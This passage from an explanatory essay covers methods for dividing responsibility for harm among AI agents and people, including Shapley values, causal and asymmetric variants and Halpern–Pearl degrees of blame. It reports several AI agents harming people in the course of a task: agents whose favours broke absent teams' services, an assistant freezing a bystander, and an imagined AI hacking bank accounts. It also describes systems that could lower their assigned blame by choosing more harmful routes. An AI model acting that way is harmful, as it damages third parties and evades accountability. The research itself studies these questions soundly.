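Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts of a 5 × 5 grid for each of four ability levels. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The figures are the percentages of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

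| What the assistant could do | Maximise user's empowerment | Infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27 | 96 |

The assistant in the 96% case froze the bystander even though it had no impact penalty. Yang and colleagues suspect that it did so because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

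Some of the losses depend on the choice of reference. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box because doing so wouldn't help the user. A random assistant sometimes moves it by accident, so the trained assistant counts as harmful when compared with a random one, but not when compared with no assistant.

Measuring people's losses separately also helps with the vase. Locking the door takes away some of a person's control, so it can have a penalty of its own. If that penalty is more than 4 and the robot also gets the full penalty for a broken vase, it leaves the door open on Monday and has no reason to use anyone on Tuesday. With these numbers, no single share of the vase penalty could achieve both results. But the robot is still penalized for other people's free choices, so it has a reason not to put anything breakable or useful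 within their reach.

A test with language models suggests that undivided penalties can work in practice. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate programming tasks in a shared codebase. One agent often needed a change to a file that the other owned, which the owner could make as a favour. Some of these files also affected services belonging to teams absent from the conversation. In the tasks designed as traps, the obvious change broke an absent team's service, but a safe alternative always existed.

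Across four models, 43.7% of the favours in these tasks harmed an absent team. The rate was between 25% and 75% for the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models, depending on the warm-up tasks, but no more than 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers confirmed that a favour was harmful by undoing it and checking whether the absent team's tests passed again. This is the same comparison used in a difference reward, with leaving the file alone as the default action.

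They then tried three remedies on the GPT model, with 200 trap tasks for each. Under the harm penalty, both agents lost 10 points for every test that failed in an absent team's service. The two kinds of feedback left the scores alone and reported the damage before the next task. Raw feedback named the files responsible, while causal feedback also identified the exact change whose reversal would repair the service. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

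| | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Harm penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours without anyone having to divide responsibility for the damage between the agent that asked and the agent that agreed. It also discouraged some safe help. In one task, the owner made a harmless change when there was no penalty, but under the penalty it only expressed approval and left the file alone. Causal feedback prevented almost as much harm and left the agents more willing to help. However, agents under the penalty also received repeated reports of the harm, so some of their improvement may have come from that information rather than the penalty.

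Measuring each assistant's effect separately misses the same harm that the difference reward misses. If two assistants stood in the same doorway, each would appear to do no harm to the person trying to get through, because the other would block the way even if the first were gone.

It also doesn't settle how much one person's loss should count against another's gain. In a separate test by Yang and colleagues, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. When they trained it to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell. They weighted the two people equally, and note that the method doesn't establish whether that is right. Their bystander followed a fixed route-planning program, so the results don't cover people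 who learn to avoid the assistant or get in its way.

Somebody may still owe the worker compensation for her 12 minutes. Separate measurements can't divide that compensation among the carts' owners because, like difference rewards, they don't necessarily add up to 12 minutes.

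## How should shares be set when an AI acts first and a person responds?

Suppose an AI system recommends deleting a shared folder to free up disk space, an employee approves, and a colleague loses the only copy of her work. The system deletes a folder only if it has recommended the deletion and the employee has approved it. The employee approves 80% of such recommendations and never approves a deletion without one. If we set the colleague's loss at 1, the shares used to divide her compensation need to add up to 1. Shapley shares do, but they don't reflect whether one party prompted the other.

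The ordinary Shapley value assigns 0.5 each to the system and the employee. In one of the two joining orders, the employee approves before there is anything to approve, yet this order counts as much as the real one. The calculation also sets the harm from the recommendation alone at 0 because it assumes that an absent employee refuses, but this system's recommendations lead to a deletion four times out of five.

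One variant of the Shapley value corrects for time and another for influence. Both come from research on explaining machine learning models' predictions, where the players are a model's inputs, such as a person's age and education.

### Restricting the order

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user decide how much each joining order counts:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) · [v(i and everyone before i) − v(everyone before i)]

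Here π is an order, w(π) is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To emphasise root causes, we use only the orders in which causes come before their effects, and to emphasise immediate causes, only the reverse orders. The shares still add up to the total and satisfy the null player and additivity conditions, but not symmetry.

Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When age, sex, race and native country had to come first in the ordering, sex had the largest value of any input, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also used.

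Restricting the order isn't enough in the folder example. If the system goes first, its recommendation does no harm by itself, so the system gets 0 and the employee gets 1. If the employee goes first, the shares are reversed. Whoever goes last gets the full share because we are still assuming that an absent employee refuses.

### Letting the absent person respond

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the coalition values instead:

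v(S) = E[ outcome | do(the members of S act as they did) ]

E means the average. The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that we set these actions ourselves and let everything that depends on them respond. If we set only the recommendation, the employee responds as he usually does, so the expected harm is 0.8. If we set only the approval, the harm is 0, assuming that an absent system recommends nothing.

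If the system is counted first, it adds 0.8 and the employee adds the remaining 0.2. If the employee is counted first, he adds 0 and the system adds 1. Averaging the two orders gives the system 0.9 and the employee 0.1. Each cell in the table lists the system's share first.

| Joining order | Absent employee refuses | Absent employee responds as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
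| System first | 0 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Employee first | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Heskes and colleagues also split each share into a direct and an indirect part. The system's 0.9 is made up of 0.5 for supplying something the deletion needed and 0.4 for influencing the employee. The ordinary Shapley value includes only the direct part.

Frye and colleagues calculate coalition values by observing actions rather than setting them, so the values include what we can infer from an action as well as what it causes. The employee approves a deletion only when the system recommends it, so his approval tells us that the system recommended it. The harm from his approval alone then becomes 1 instead of 0. If recommendations are rare, averaging over both orders gives about 0.4 to the system and 0.6 to the employee. These shares measure how well each action predicts the loss, which is a poor basis for deciding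 who caused it.

### How free was the employee to refuse?

Setting equal shares means assuming that the recommendation did not influence the employee and that he would have refused by default. This assumption fits a reviewer with the time, information and authority to say no.

The figures 0.9 and 0.1 are based on the assumption that the employee's approval is largely a predictable result of the recommendation. Placing the system first in the order keeps that assumption but follows the real sequence of events. The system is then responsible for creating an 80% risk, and the employee for turning that risk into a certainty.

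Putting the employee first in the order makes sense if he gave his approval in advance. Suppose he had signed a blanket permission for deletions a month earlier. He would have had no chance to refuse when the system chose this folder, and the system's choice would have determined whether it was deleted.

However, using a person's usual behaviour as the comparison can assign the same total loss to a careless reviewer and a careful one. If a reviewer approves a fraction p of harmful recommendations, then with the system first his share of each loss is 1 − p. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 harmful recommendations. One approves 99 of them and gets 0.01 of each loss, for a total of 0.99. The other approves one and gets 0.99 of that loss, so his total is the same. COMA has the same weakness, since it also compares agents with their own habits.

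We could compare the employee with a competent reviewer instead. If a competent reviewer would approve 10% of these recommendations, the employee's share of each loss is 0.9. The careless reviewer's total is then 89.1 and the careful one's is 0.9, which is much more sensible. But an employee who has to check hundreds of requests an hour may not realistically be able to meet that standard.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) separates a person's role responsibility, the duties they are accountable for, from their causal responsibility, their actual contribution to the outcome. The model measures causal responsibility. An employee's causal share could be 0.1 even if checking deletions was entirely his job.

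### Shares as penalties

When the system goes first, its share is 0.8 whatever the employee decides. If he refuses, no harm occurs, so the shares must add up to 0, and he gets −0.8 for preventing the expected loss. A developer who penalises the system by 0.8 for every such recommendation gives it the right incentive, because 0.8 is the expected harm. If the developer applies the 0.8 penalty only after an actual loss, the average penalty falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is too low.

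Shares can still reward a worse choice when the system decides who will act. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove this for credit in fields such as software and science, including credit that follows chronological order. In their setting, a programmer may get more credit for writing an inferior program than for reusing someone else's better one.

The same construction works for harm. Suppose the system can clear the disk itself, which will make people lose 1 hour of work, or leave the job to a contractor's script, which will make them lose 12. Its share is 1 hour if it does the job and 0 if it leaves the job to the script, because the calculation then counts it as contributing nothing to the harm. A system that minimises its own share will therefore choose the script, even though the script does more harm.

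Doron-Arad and Mossel's theorem covers every rule that divides the whole amount, gives null players nothing and satisfies additivity or a weaker substitute. They point out that we can still build the alternatives into the coalition values. Here, that would mean counting the system's decision to leave the job to the script as an action whose effect is 11 avoidable hours.

### Following an effect through other agents

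Over many moves, an AI's action can change the world directly and also change what a person does. Triantafyllou and colleagues studied both effects in their sepsis simulator, where treatment lasts up to 20 rounds and a simulated clinician can override the AI.

Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but would probably have survived if it had recommended E. Treatment E may be better medicine, or the recommendation may have made the clinician act differently. The agent-specific effect measures the second possibility by comparing three versions of events:

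1. The AI recommends E, and everybody responds naturally.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did.
3. The AI recommends C and repeats all its real later actions, while the clinician does what she would have done in the first version.

The difference in outcome between the third version and the second is the effect that passes through the clinician. A simpler method, which holds the AI's later actions fixed and lets the clinician react to those, can miss this effect. If she ignores recommendations and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical, the simpler method would give an effect of zero through her, even if treatment E would have changed when the patient became critical and so when she took over.

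Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 100 failed treatments at each level of the clinician's trust in the AI. They kept 9,197 alternative actions, each of which would have had at least a 0.8 probability of saving the patient. When trust was 0.6, on a scale where 1 means never overriding the AI, nearly 40% of the alternative AI actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. In these cases, an investigator who looked only at outcomes might conclude that the AI had recommended the wrong drug, when most of the benefit of the alternative action would have come from the clinician behaving differently.

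### Splitting the whole effect

Their follow-up, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, divides an action's whole effect into a part that passes through later actions and a part that passes through the environment:

total effect = (third version − what happened) + (first version − third version)

In the third version in this formula, every agent, including the AI, takes the later actions it would have taken after the change. The first bracket is the part of the effect that passes through the agents, and the second is what the environment adds.

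In one simulated case, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation in round 10, and the treatment failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if she had instead given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure. Of this effect, 54.4% passes through the patient's condition and 45.6% through what the clinician and the AI would have done next. The Shapley value then divides the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI.

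They suggest holding the clinician responsible for 73.5% of the effect, because she could be expected to foresee how her choice affected the patient but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. This implies that about 19% of the effect passes through her own later decisions and 26.5% through the AI's. The AI isn't automatically at fault for that 26.5%, because it would only have been responding to her.

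In the experiment with two carriers and a language model, delivering a pink object earned 180 points and a green one earned 150, with random penalties along the way. In the original run, both carriers delivered pink objects and the team scored 183.2. After the researchers switched one carrier to a green object, the team scored 199.0, because the drop in penalties outweighed the lower reward for the green object. Each score comes from a single run, so the gain of 15.8 is only an illustration.

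In a second test, the researchers changed the language model's instruction instead of the carrier's action. The total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the carrier's response and none directly through the environment. This describes only the route the effect took, so it doesn't clear the AI of responsibility.

The formula's split also depends on which part of the effect it measures first. In the folder example, the loss would not have happened without the system's recommendation, so the total effect is −1. If we keep the recommendation but have the employee act as he would have without it, he refuses and the folder survives, so the effect through his response is −1. If we remove the recommendation but keep his approval, the folder also survives, so the effect apart from his response is also −1. These two effects add up to −2, twice the total. The formula assigns the whole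 −1 to the employee's response because it measures that part first, and it would assign his response nothing if it measured the other part first.

### Tests on human decisions

The clinician in these experiments is a program. Triantafyllou and colleagues recommend checking that their measures agree with people's intuitions and norms before anyone uses them in fields such as healthcare.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley shares tend to assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. They prefer to ask what each party ought to have known and done. In their first case study, GPT-4 replaced one of two people who graded school essays. The agreement between the new grades and the original ones was 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they report a degree of blame of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This treats the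 original grades as perfect, so any mistake the human graders made counts against the new system.

Their second study used 5,863 chest X-rays. A weak AI model diagnosed pneumonia when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to a "doctor", which was actually a stronger AI model. The system made 158 errors:

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible under the paper's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor would have been right, but the AI didn't ask | 73 | the AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
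| The doctor would also have been wrong, and the AI didn't ask | 83 | the AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| The AI asked, and the doctor was wrong | 2 | the doctor |

For the 83 errors in the middle row, asking a doctor would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer responsible, because the AI should have considered that a doctor might help. This judgement is about duty and could not have come from comparing outcomes. Their rule doesn't specify how to divide responsibility between the AI and the designer, and they leave sequences of decisions for future work.

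*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes two earlier laboratory experiments in which people made decisions with a simple automated aid. It compares the average share of the outcome that came uniquely from the person with a theoretical prediction and with how responsible the participants felt. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, later developed measures of human responsibility for single past events. Both studies are closer to real decisions than the sepsis simulator, but neither tests whether causal or asymmetric Shapley shares are fair.

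In more recent studies, people judge invented incidents. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) described a user whose AI system stole money by hacking bank accounts. About 160 participants gave the AI and the user separate ratings from 0 to 100.

| Who made the choices | AI as cause | User as cause | AI's blame | User's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
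| User chose the goal and the method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The two ratings add up to well over 100 in every row, so the participants didn't treat responsibility as a fixed amount. They also assigned more responsibility to whoever had chosen the method than to whoever acted first or last.

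Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the two performed the same action. Shapley shares can't reproduce this difference unless the coalition values differ, because the formula doesn't distinguish between people and machines. When the AI specifies the hacking and the person carries it out, the participants' judgement also conflicts with the 0.9 and 0.1 split, which assigns most of the responsibility to whoever prompted the action.

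*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found a similar tendency in four studies with 1,801 participants. When it was unclear who was responsible for a harmful mistake, people assigned more responsibility to a person working with an AI than to one working with another person. They seem to have seen the AI as less free to choose.

These judgements show what people are likely to accept, but they are a weak test of whether a calculation is correct. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, found that people working with several AI agents often failed to identify which actions had caused a failure, and blamed the wrong agents. People also consider more than causation, which is all that a causal share addresses. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asks mock jurors whether each party caused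 the harm, intended it, should have prevented it, and could have done so with reasonable effort.

### Who chooses the order and the causal model?

*shapr* (2025), a software package that calculates asymmetric and causal Shapley values, requires its user to specify which inputs come before others. For causal values, the user must also specify where there may be hidden common causes. If the AI's developer makes these choices, it can get any share from 0 to 1 for its system, as the folder table shows.

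Experts also disagree about the causal model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that when we explain an algorithm, changing one input should leave the others unchanged, however the things they represent are connected in the world. For the folder, this would mean treating the approval as a separate input to the deletion program and keeping the shares at 0.5 each. That is a reasonable account of how the program works, but it leaves out the system's influence on the employee.

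People who agree that influence should count may still disagree about how strong it was. Suppose deadlines make the system recommend more deletions and also make the employee approve more of them. He approves 80% of the system's recommendations, but would approve only 30% if they came at random times. Using 0.3 instead of 0.8 lowers the system's share from 0.9 to 0.65 and raises the employee's from 0.1 to 0.35. A trial with randomly timed recommendations could measure the difference if the company used dummy folders.

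Assumptions about hidden factors can matter as much. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their estimates of agent-specific effects on a simpler simulation whose true causal model they knew. Their method uses an assumed ordering of the agents' possible actions to work out what people would have done, and assuming the wrong ordering sometimes caused large errors. In the sepsis simulator, five other orderings gave similar patterns, but there was no true answer to compare them with.

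A dispute about who came first matters less when the system strongly influences the employee. If the absent employee responds as usual, the system's share is between 0.8 and 1 however we weight the two orders. If he approved only 10% of recommendations, it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. Heskes and colleagues suggest that it may be better to restrict the order when events have a clear sequence, but warn that this makes the shares more sensitive to mistakes in the causal model. In one of their examples, two inputs have equal shares of 1/4. Declaring that one comes first, even though it doesn't influence the other, changes the shares to 0 and 1/2.

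In a long conversation, there may be no clear first party. For example, the employee asks for more disk space, the system proposes some folders, he excludes one, and it revises the list. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats each action in a sequence as a separate player, so a person's share could be the sum of their actions' shares. This avoids having to place all of the employee's actions before or after all of the system's. It still requires a model of how changing each message would have affected the next. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that even a full trace of who influenced what cannot determine who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm.

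## How do degrees of causal responsibility differ from Shapley shares?

A Shapley share is a portion of a total. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) propose a degree of responsibility, which measures how close one agent's action came to deciding the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. These degrees don't divide up a total, so two agents can both have a degree of 1 for the same harm.

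### Causes and contingencies

The measure builds on an account of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which they designed to cope with backups. In the earlier example of Suzy and Billy, Suzy's stone breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. A Halpern–Pearl model lists the relevant facts as variables and gives a rule for each:

- Suzy's stone hits if she throws.
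- Billy's stone hits if he throws and Suzy's stone doesn't hit.
- The bottle breaks if either stone hits.

Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking if the breakage depends on it under some contingency, meaning a hypothetical setting of the other variables. In the contingency where Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks if Suzy throws and stays intact if she doesn't, so her throw is a cause.

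So far, the same argument would make Billy's throw a cause too. The definition therefore also requires that the outcome still follow from the action under the contingency, no matter which intermediate events we restore to what they really were. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's stone breaks the bottle. But his stone never actually hit it, and when we restore that fact, the bottle survives, so his throw isn't a cause.

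The degree of responsibility is 0 for anything that isn't a cause. For a cause, it is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on this action. Billy has to change his mind before Suzy's throw matters, so k is 1 and her degree is 1/2.

Even in this small model, Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies we allow. If we let Billy throw but keep the fact that his stone doesn't hit, Suzy's throw is decisive without any changes, and her degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest excluding that contingency because Billy's aim is perfect and he would not have missed.

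### Two votes and a corridor

Suppose eleven people vote, and six votes are enough to win. For the Shapley shares, we count an absent voter as voting against the winner.

| Result | Other votes that must change | Degree of each winning voter | Sum of degrees | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1/7 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.7 | 1/8 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.8 | 1/11 |

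The degree of responsibility depends on the margin of victory, while the Shapley share depends on how many people are on the winning side. In a 6–5 vote, any winning voter could have changed the result alone, which a share of 1/6 doesn't show. But a winning voter in a 1–0 vote and one in a 100–99 vote both have a degree of 1, although their Shapley shares are 1 and 1/100. Chockler and Halpern concede that the voter in the 100–99 case may feel less responsible, and mention work by Halpern and a colleague on a definition that uses the Shapley value to separate such cases.

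In the corridor, the outcome is that people can't get past.

| Carts in the corridor | Degrees | Shapley shares of 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |
| Three | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Three, with cart 1 wide enough to block it alone | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 8, 2, 2 |

With three ordinary carts, cart 1 matters only if one of the others leaves. The difference reward is 0 here, so the degree improves on it by showing that each cart was one change away from being decisive. But the degree doesn't reflect the wide cart in the last row, because it depends only on how many changes are needed, not on how much each agent contributed to the danger.

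Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. They suggest giving each variable a weight and defining the degree as

weight of this action / (weight of this action + weight of the other changes needed)

Weighting doesn't help with the paper's own example. The porch would have held if either person had stayed away, so no other changes are needed to make either person's presence decisive, and both still have a degree of 1. The paper puts the unweighted degrees at 1/2, but its definition gives 1. Weighting does help when either load alone would have collapsed the porch. If the porch could hold only 50 pounds, the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

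### Why the degrees need not add up

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that degrees of responsibility lie between 0 and 1 but don't behave like probabilities. The degrees add up to 2 in the case with two carts and to 1.5 in the case with three. An insurer dividing 12 minutes of compensation would have to rescale them, and rescaling gives equal shares within each case, which hides the difference between the cases.

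Degrees of causal responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, which is an advantage when several agents could each have prevented the harm. If two carts together cause a blockage, each driver can accept that staying out would have prevented it, without arguing over how to divide the responsibility.

Degrees of responsibility also help when a party is missing from the list. If one of two or three ordinary carts is unlisted, the others' Shapley shares rise, but their degrees stay the same. Leaving a party out removes contingencies we could have considered, so it can lower the others' degrees but not raise them. If the unlisted cart is wide enough to block the corridor alone, the two listed carts' degrees drop from 1/2 to 0.

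### What the agent could have believed

Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing exactly what happened. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame instead averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighting each by how likely the agent thought it was.

In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he dies. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

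Suppose cart 1 is about to enter the corridor and assigns probability 0.3 to one other cart entering at the same moment, 0.2 to two others, and 0.5 to none. Its degree of blame for a blockage is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.4, whatever the other carts then do.

A cart whose software never considers other carts would have a degree of blame of 0. That would reward a developer for leaving out a sensor, so it matters whose beliefs we use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug side effect that the doctor didn't know about. His degree of blame is 0 relative to his actual beliefs, but high relative to what he should have known from the medical literature.

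We can also calculate the average after the harm, using what we have learned since. Suppose a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before the neighbour is ill, the expected cost of spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying was responsible is one in three, so the farmer's share of the damage is $100. Charging the farmer $100 for each cold averages $30, the same as the expected cost.

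### When agents respond to one another

AI agents usually act many times and adapt to what others do, whereas voters act once. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies teams whose members each see only part of the situation, and reports faults in two standard tests of causation.

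Under the but-for test, the causes of an outcome are a smallest set of actions that we would have to change to avoid it. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water, and would have tried again later if the water had still been clean. To save the victim, we have to prevent the first poisoning and also make sure that the assassin does nothing at the second opportunity. The test therefore counts the assassin's inaction at the second opportunity, which is what actually happened, as one of the causes of death.

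Halpern's later revision of the Halpern–Pearl definition handles that case because it lets us hold other actions as they actually happened. But it has trouble when a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water and the assassin, seeing this, poisons the wine. If we hold the poison in the wine fixed and move the antidote there, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. Yet the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

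Triantafyllou and colleagues start from the smallest set of actions that would have to change for the outcome to change. An action in that set is a cause if the agent would have had the same information in the changed history as in the real one. Otherwise, it is only part of the contingency. Under this rule, the first poisoning is a cause and the later inaction is a contingency. The bodyguard's action is not a cause, since changing the assassin's action alone is enough.

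The persistent assassin also shows a problem with the degree of responsibility. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1. One who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because the second attempt must be removed before the outcome depends on the first. An agent could therefore halve its degree by planning to repeat the harm. To prevent this, the paper leaves an agent's own backup actions out of the count, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. It also takes a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, counting a cause as 0 for any agent that took no part in it. An agent's degree then reflects how many of the causes it was involved in, whereas the original measure uses only the cause that gives the agent its highest degree.

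The researchers tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. They analysed 250 games that the team under study failed to win, with between four and eight cards per player. In games where the two teammates took 12 actions in total, Halpern's revised definition misclassified at least two actions as causes in most games, by the paper's standard, and the but-for test misclassified at least three. The largest combined change in the two agents' degrees from correcting such errors in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on how the degrees were calculated. These maximums don't show how large the changes usually were.

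Even the outcome of a simple game can have many explanations. Under the new definition, one five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 combinations of causes and contingencies. The researchers found them by exhaustive search, with full knowledge of the agents' policies and of every chance event, which an investigator of a real incident would not have.

### Should ability raise blame?

Mu and Najib combine a causal test with the Shapley value. An agent passes their test if some group's behaviour doesn't guarantee the harm by itself but does once the agent's behaviour is added. They then use Shapley shares to measure how much the agent contributed, assuming everyone outside a group does whatever makes the harm least likely.

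In their example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Car 1 would have had an 80% chance of stopping if it had braked, and car 2 a 40% chance. The crash would not have happened if either had stopped.

| Cars that act as they really did | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Car 1 only (car 2 brakes) | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only (car 1 brakes) | 0.2 |
| Neither (both brake) | 0.12 |

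Car 1's share is ½ · (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and car 2's is 0.24. They add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there would have been a 12% chance of a crash even if both had braked.

The degree of blame differs from the Shapley value because it counts the overlap between the two cars' chances of preventing the crash in full for both cars. If each driver expected the other not to brake, car 1's blame is 0.8 and car 2's is 0.4, the chances that braking would have prevented the crash. These add up to 1.2, which includes twice the 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 chance that each car could have prevented the crash on its own. The Shapley value splits that 0.32 equally, giving car 1 a share of 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64 and car 2 a share of 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24.

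Under both measures, the car that was better able to stop gets more of the blame. This seems right for judging who passed up the better chance of preventing the crash, but less clearly right for setting penalties. Suppose car 1's owner had fitted cheap tyres that cut its chance of stopping to 40%. Both cars' shares would then be 0.32, so the tyres would halve car 1's share and raise car 2's by a third. To avoid this, we could treat the choice of tyres as one of the owner's actions, or compare each car with a properly maintained one.

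The causal test and the shares can also give different results. If car 1 brakes half the time and car 2 never does, no group's behaviour guarantees a crash, so neither car passes the test. Their Shapley shares are still 0.32 and 0.16. The shares are therefore more useful than the test for agents that choose at random, as many learned policies do.

### Groups that could have coordinated

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, consider 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish die. Each expects many others to overfish, so each does too. No individual could have saved the fish, and each one's expected effect on the outcome was close to 0, but the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame. (Their degrees of responsibility are 1/91, because 90 others would have to stop before one fisherman's choice mattered.)

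The paper's remedy is to ask what groups could have achieved by coordinating, and at what cost. A group's blameworthiness is

(reduction in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

for whichever plan makes this largest, where N sets how much cost counts as an excuse. If the fishermen share no common language, coordinating would be very costly, so the group's blame is small. The Shapley value then divides the full group's blame among its members.

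In another example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote against it. One member, for whom switching would have cost 2,000 units, has a blameworthiness of about 0.073. Another member, with the same beliefs but a cost of 500, has a blameworthiness of about 0.120. The whole group's blame is 0.390 in both calculations, so the difference comes from what smaller groups could have done.

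Counterintuitively, if the first member had thought social pressure was less effective, the group's blame would fall to 0.317 but her own would rise slightly to 0.079, because her vote would matter more when persuasion works less well. Friedenberg and Halpern also discuss an objection by the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, and no ingredient has a definite share of it. On that view, there is no reason to expect the members' shares to add up to the group's blame.

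### Crashes and robot faults

*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies Shapley shares to three US road accidents, rebuilt in a driving simulator from crash reports. For each moment before a crash, the method calculates how likely the crash would have been if some of the vehicles had acted as safely as possible at that moment and everybody had driven safely afterwards. It adds up the results over time and rescales the shares so that they total 1. The paper calls each share a "degree of responsibility", but it is not Chockler and Halpern's measure.

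Rescaling removes useful information about how avoidable the crash was. If the ice had given each car only a 1% chance of stopping, the crash would have been almost unavoidable, and each car's unscaled share would be about 0.01. After rescaling, each car gets 0.5. The paper also offers a shortcut for large groups, which first discards any agent that couldn't have reduced the danger by changing only its own action. This would discard every cart in the three-cart corridor.

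Engineers can apply the same ideas to the parts of one machine. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) describes a simulated robot that moves towards a person at 1 metre per second. One component detects the person and should trigger the brakes, but a faulty second component suppresses the braking. A third speeds the robot up whenever it falls below its target speed. The robot comes too close to the person after 1.7 seconds.

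Repairing the suppressor alone doesn't prevent this. The robot starts to brake, but the third component pushes it forward again, and it settles at 0.5 metres per second and comes too close after 3.3 seconds. A simple before-and-after test would therefore not identify the suppressor as a cause. But the third component was idle in the real incident, and if we hold it idle, repairing the suppressor stops the robot in time. So the suppressor is a cause, and its degree of responsibility is 1/2 because we have to hold one other component fixed.

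This identifies the fault, but the robot would still be dangerous if an engineer repaired only the suppressor. Ko also acknowledges that the test has the robot moving slowly while its drive stays idle, a combination it would never produce. The paper argues a position and reports no experiments on real robots.

Finding the smallest set of changes is hard in a large system. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) describes the exact degree as intractable and approximates it by sampling. If the search misses the smallest set, the estimated degree will be too low. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) accounts for how far each change departs from what happened, so moving an obstacle slightly no longer counts the same as moving it across the road.

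### Explanation, punishment and training

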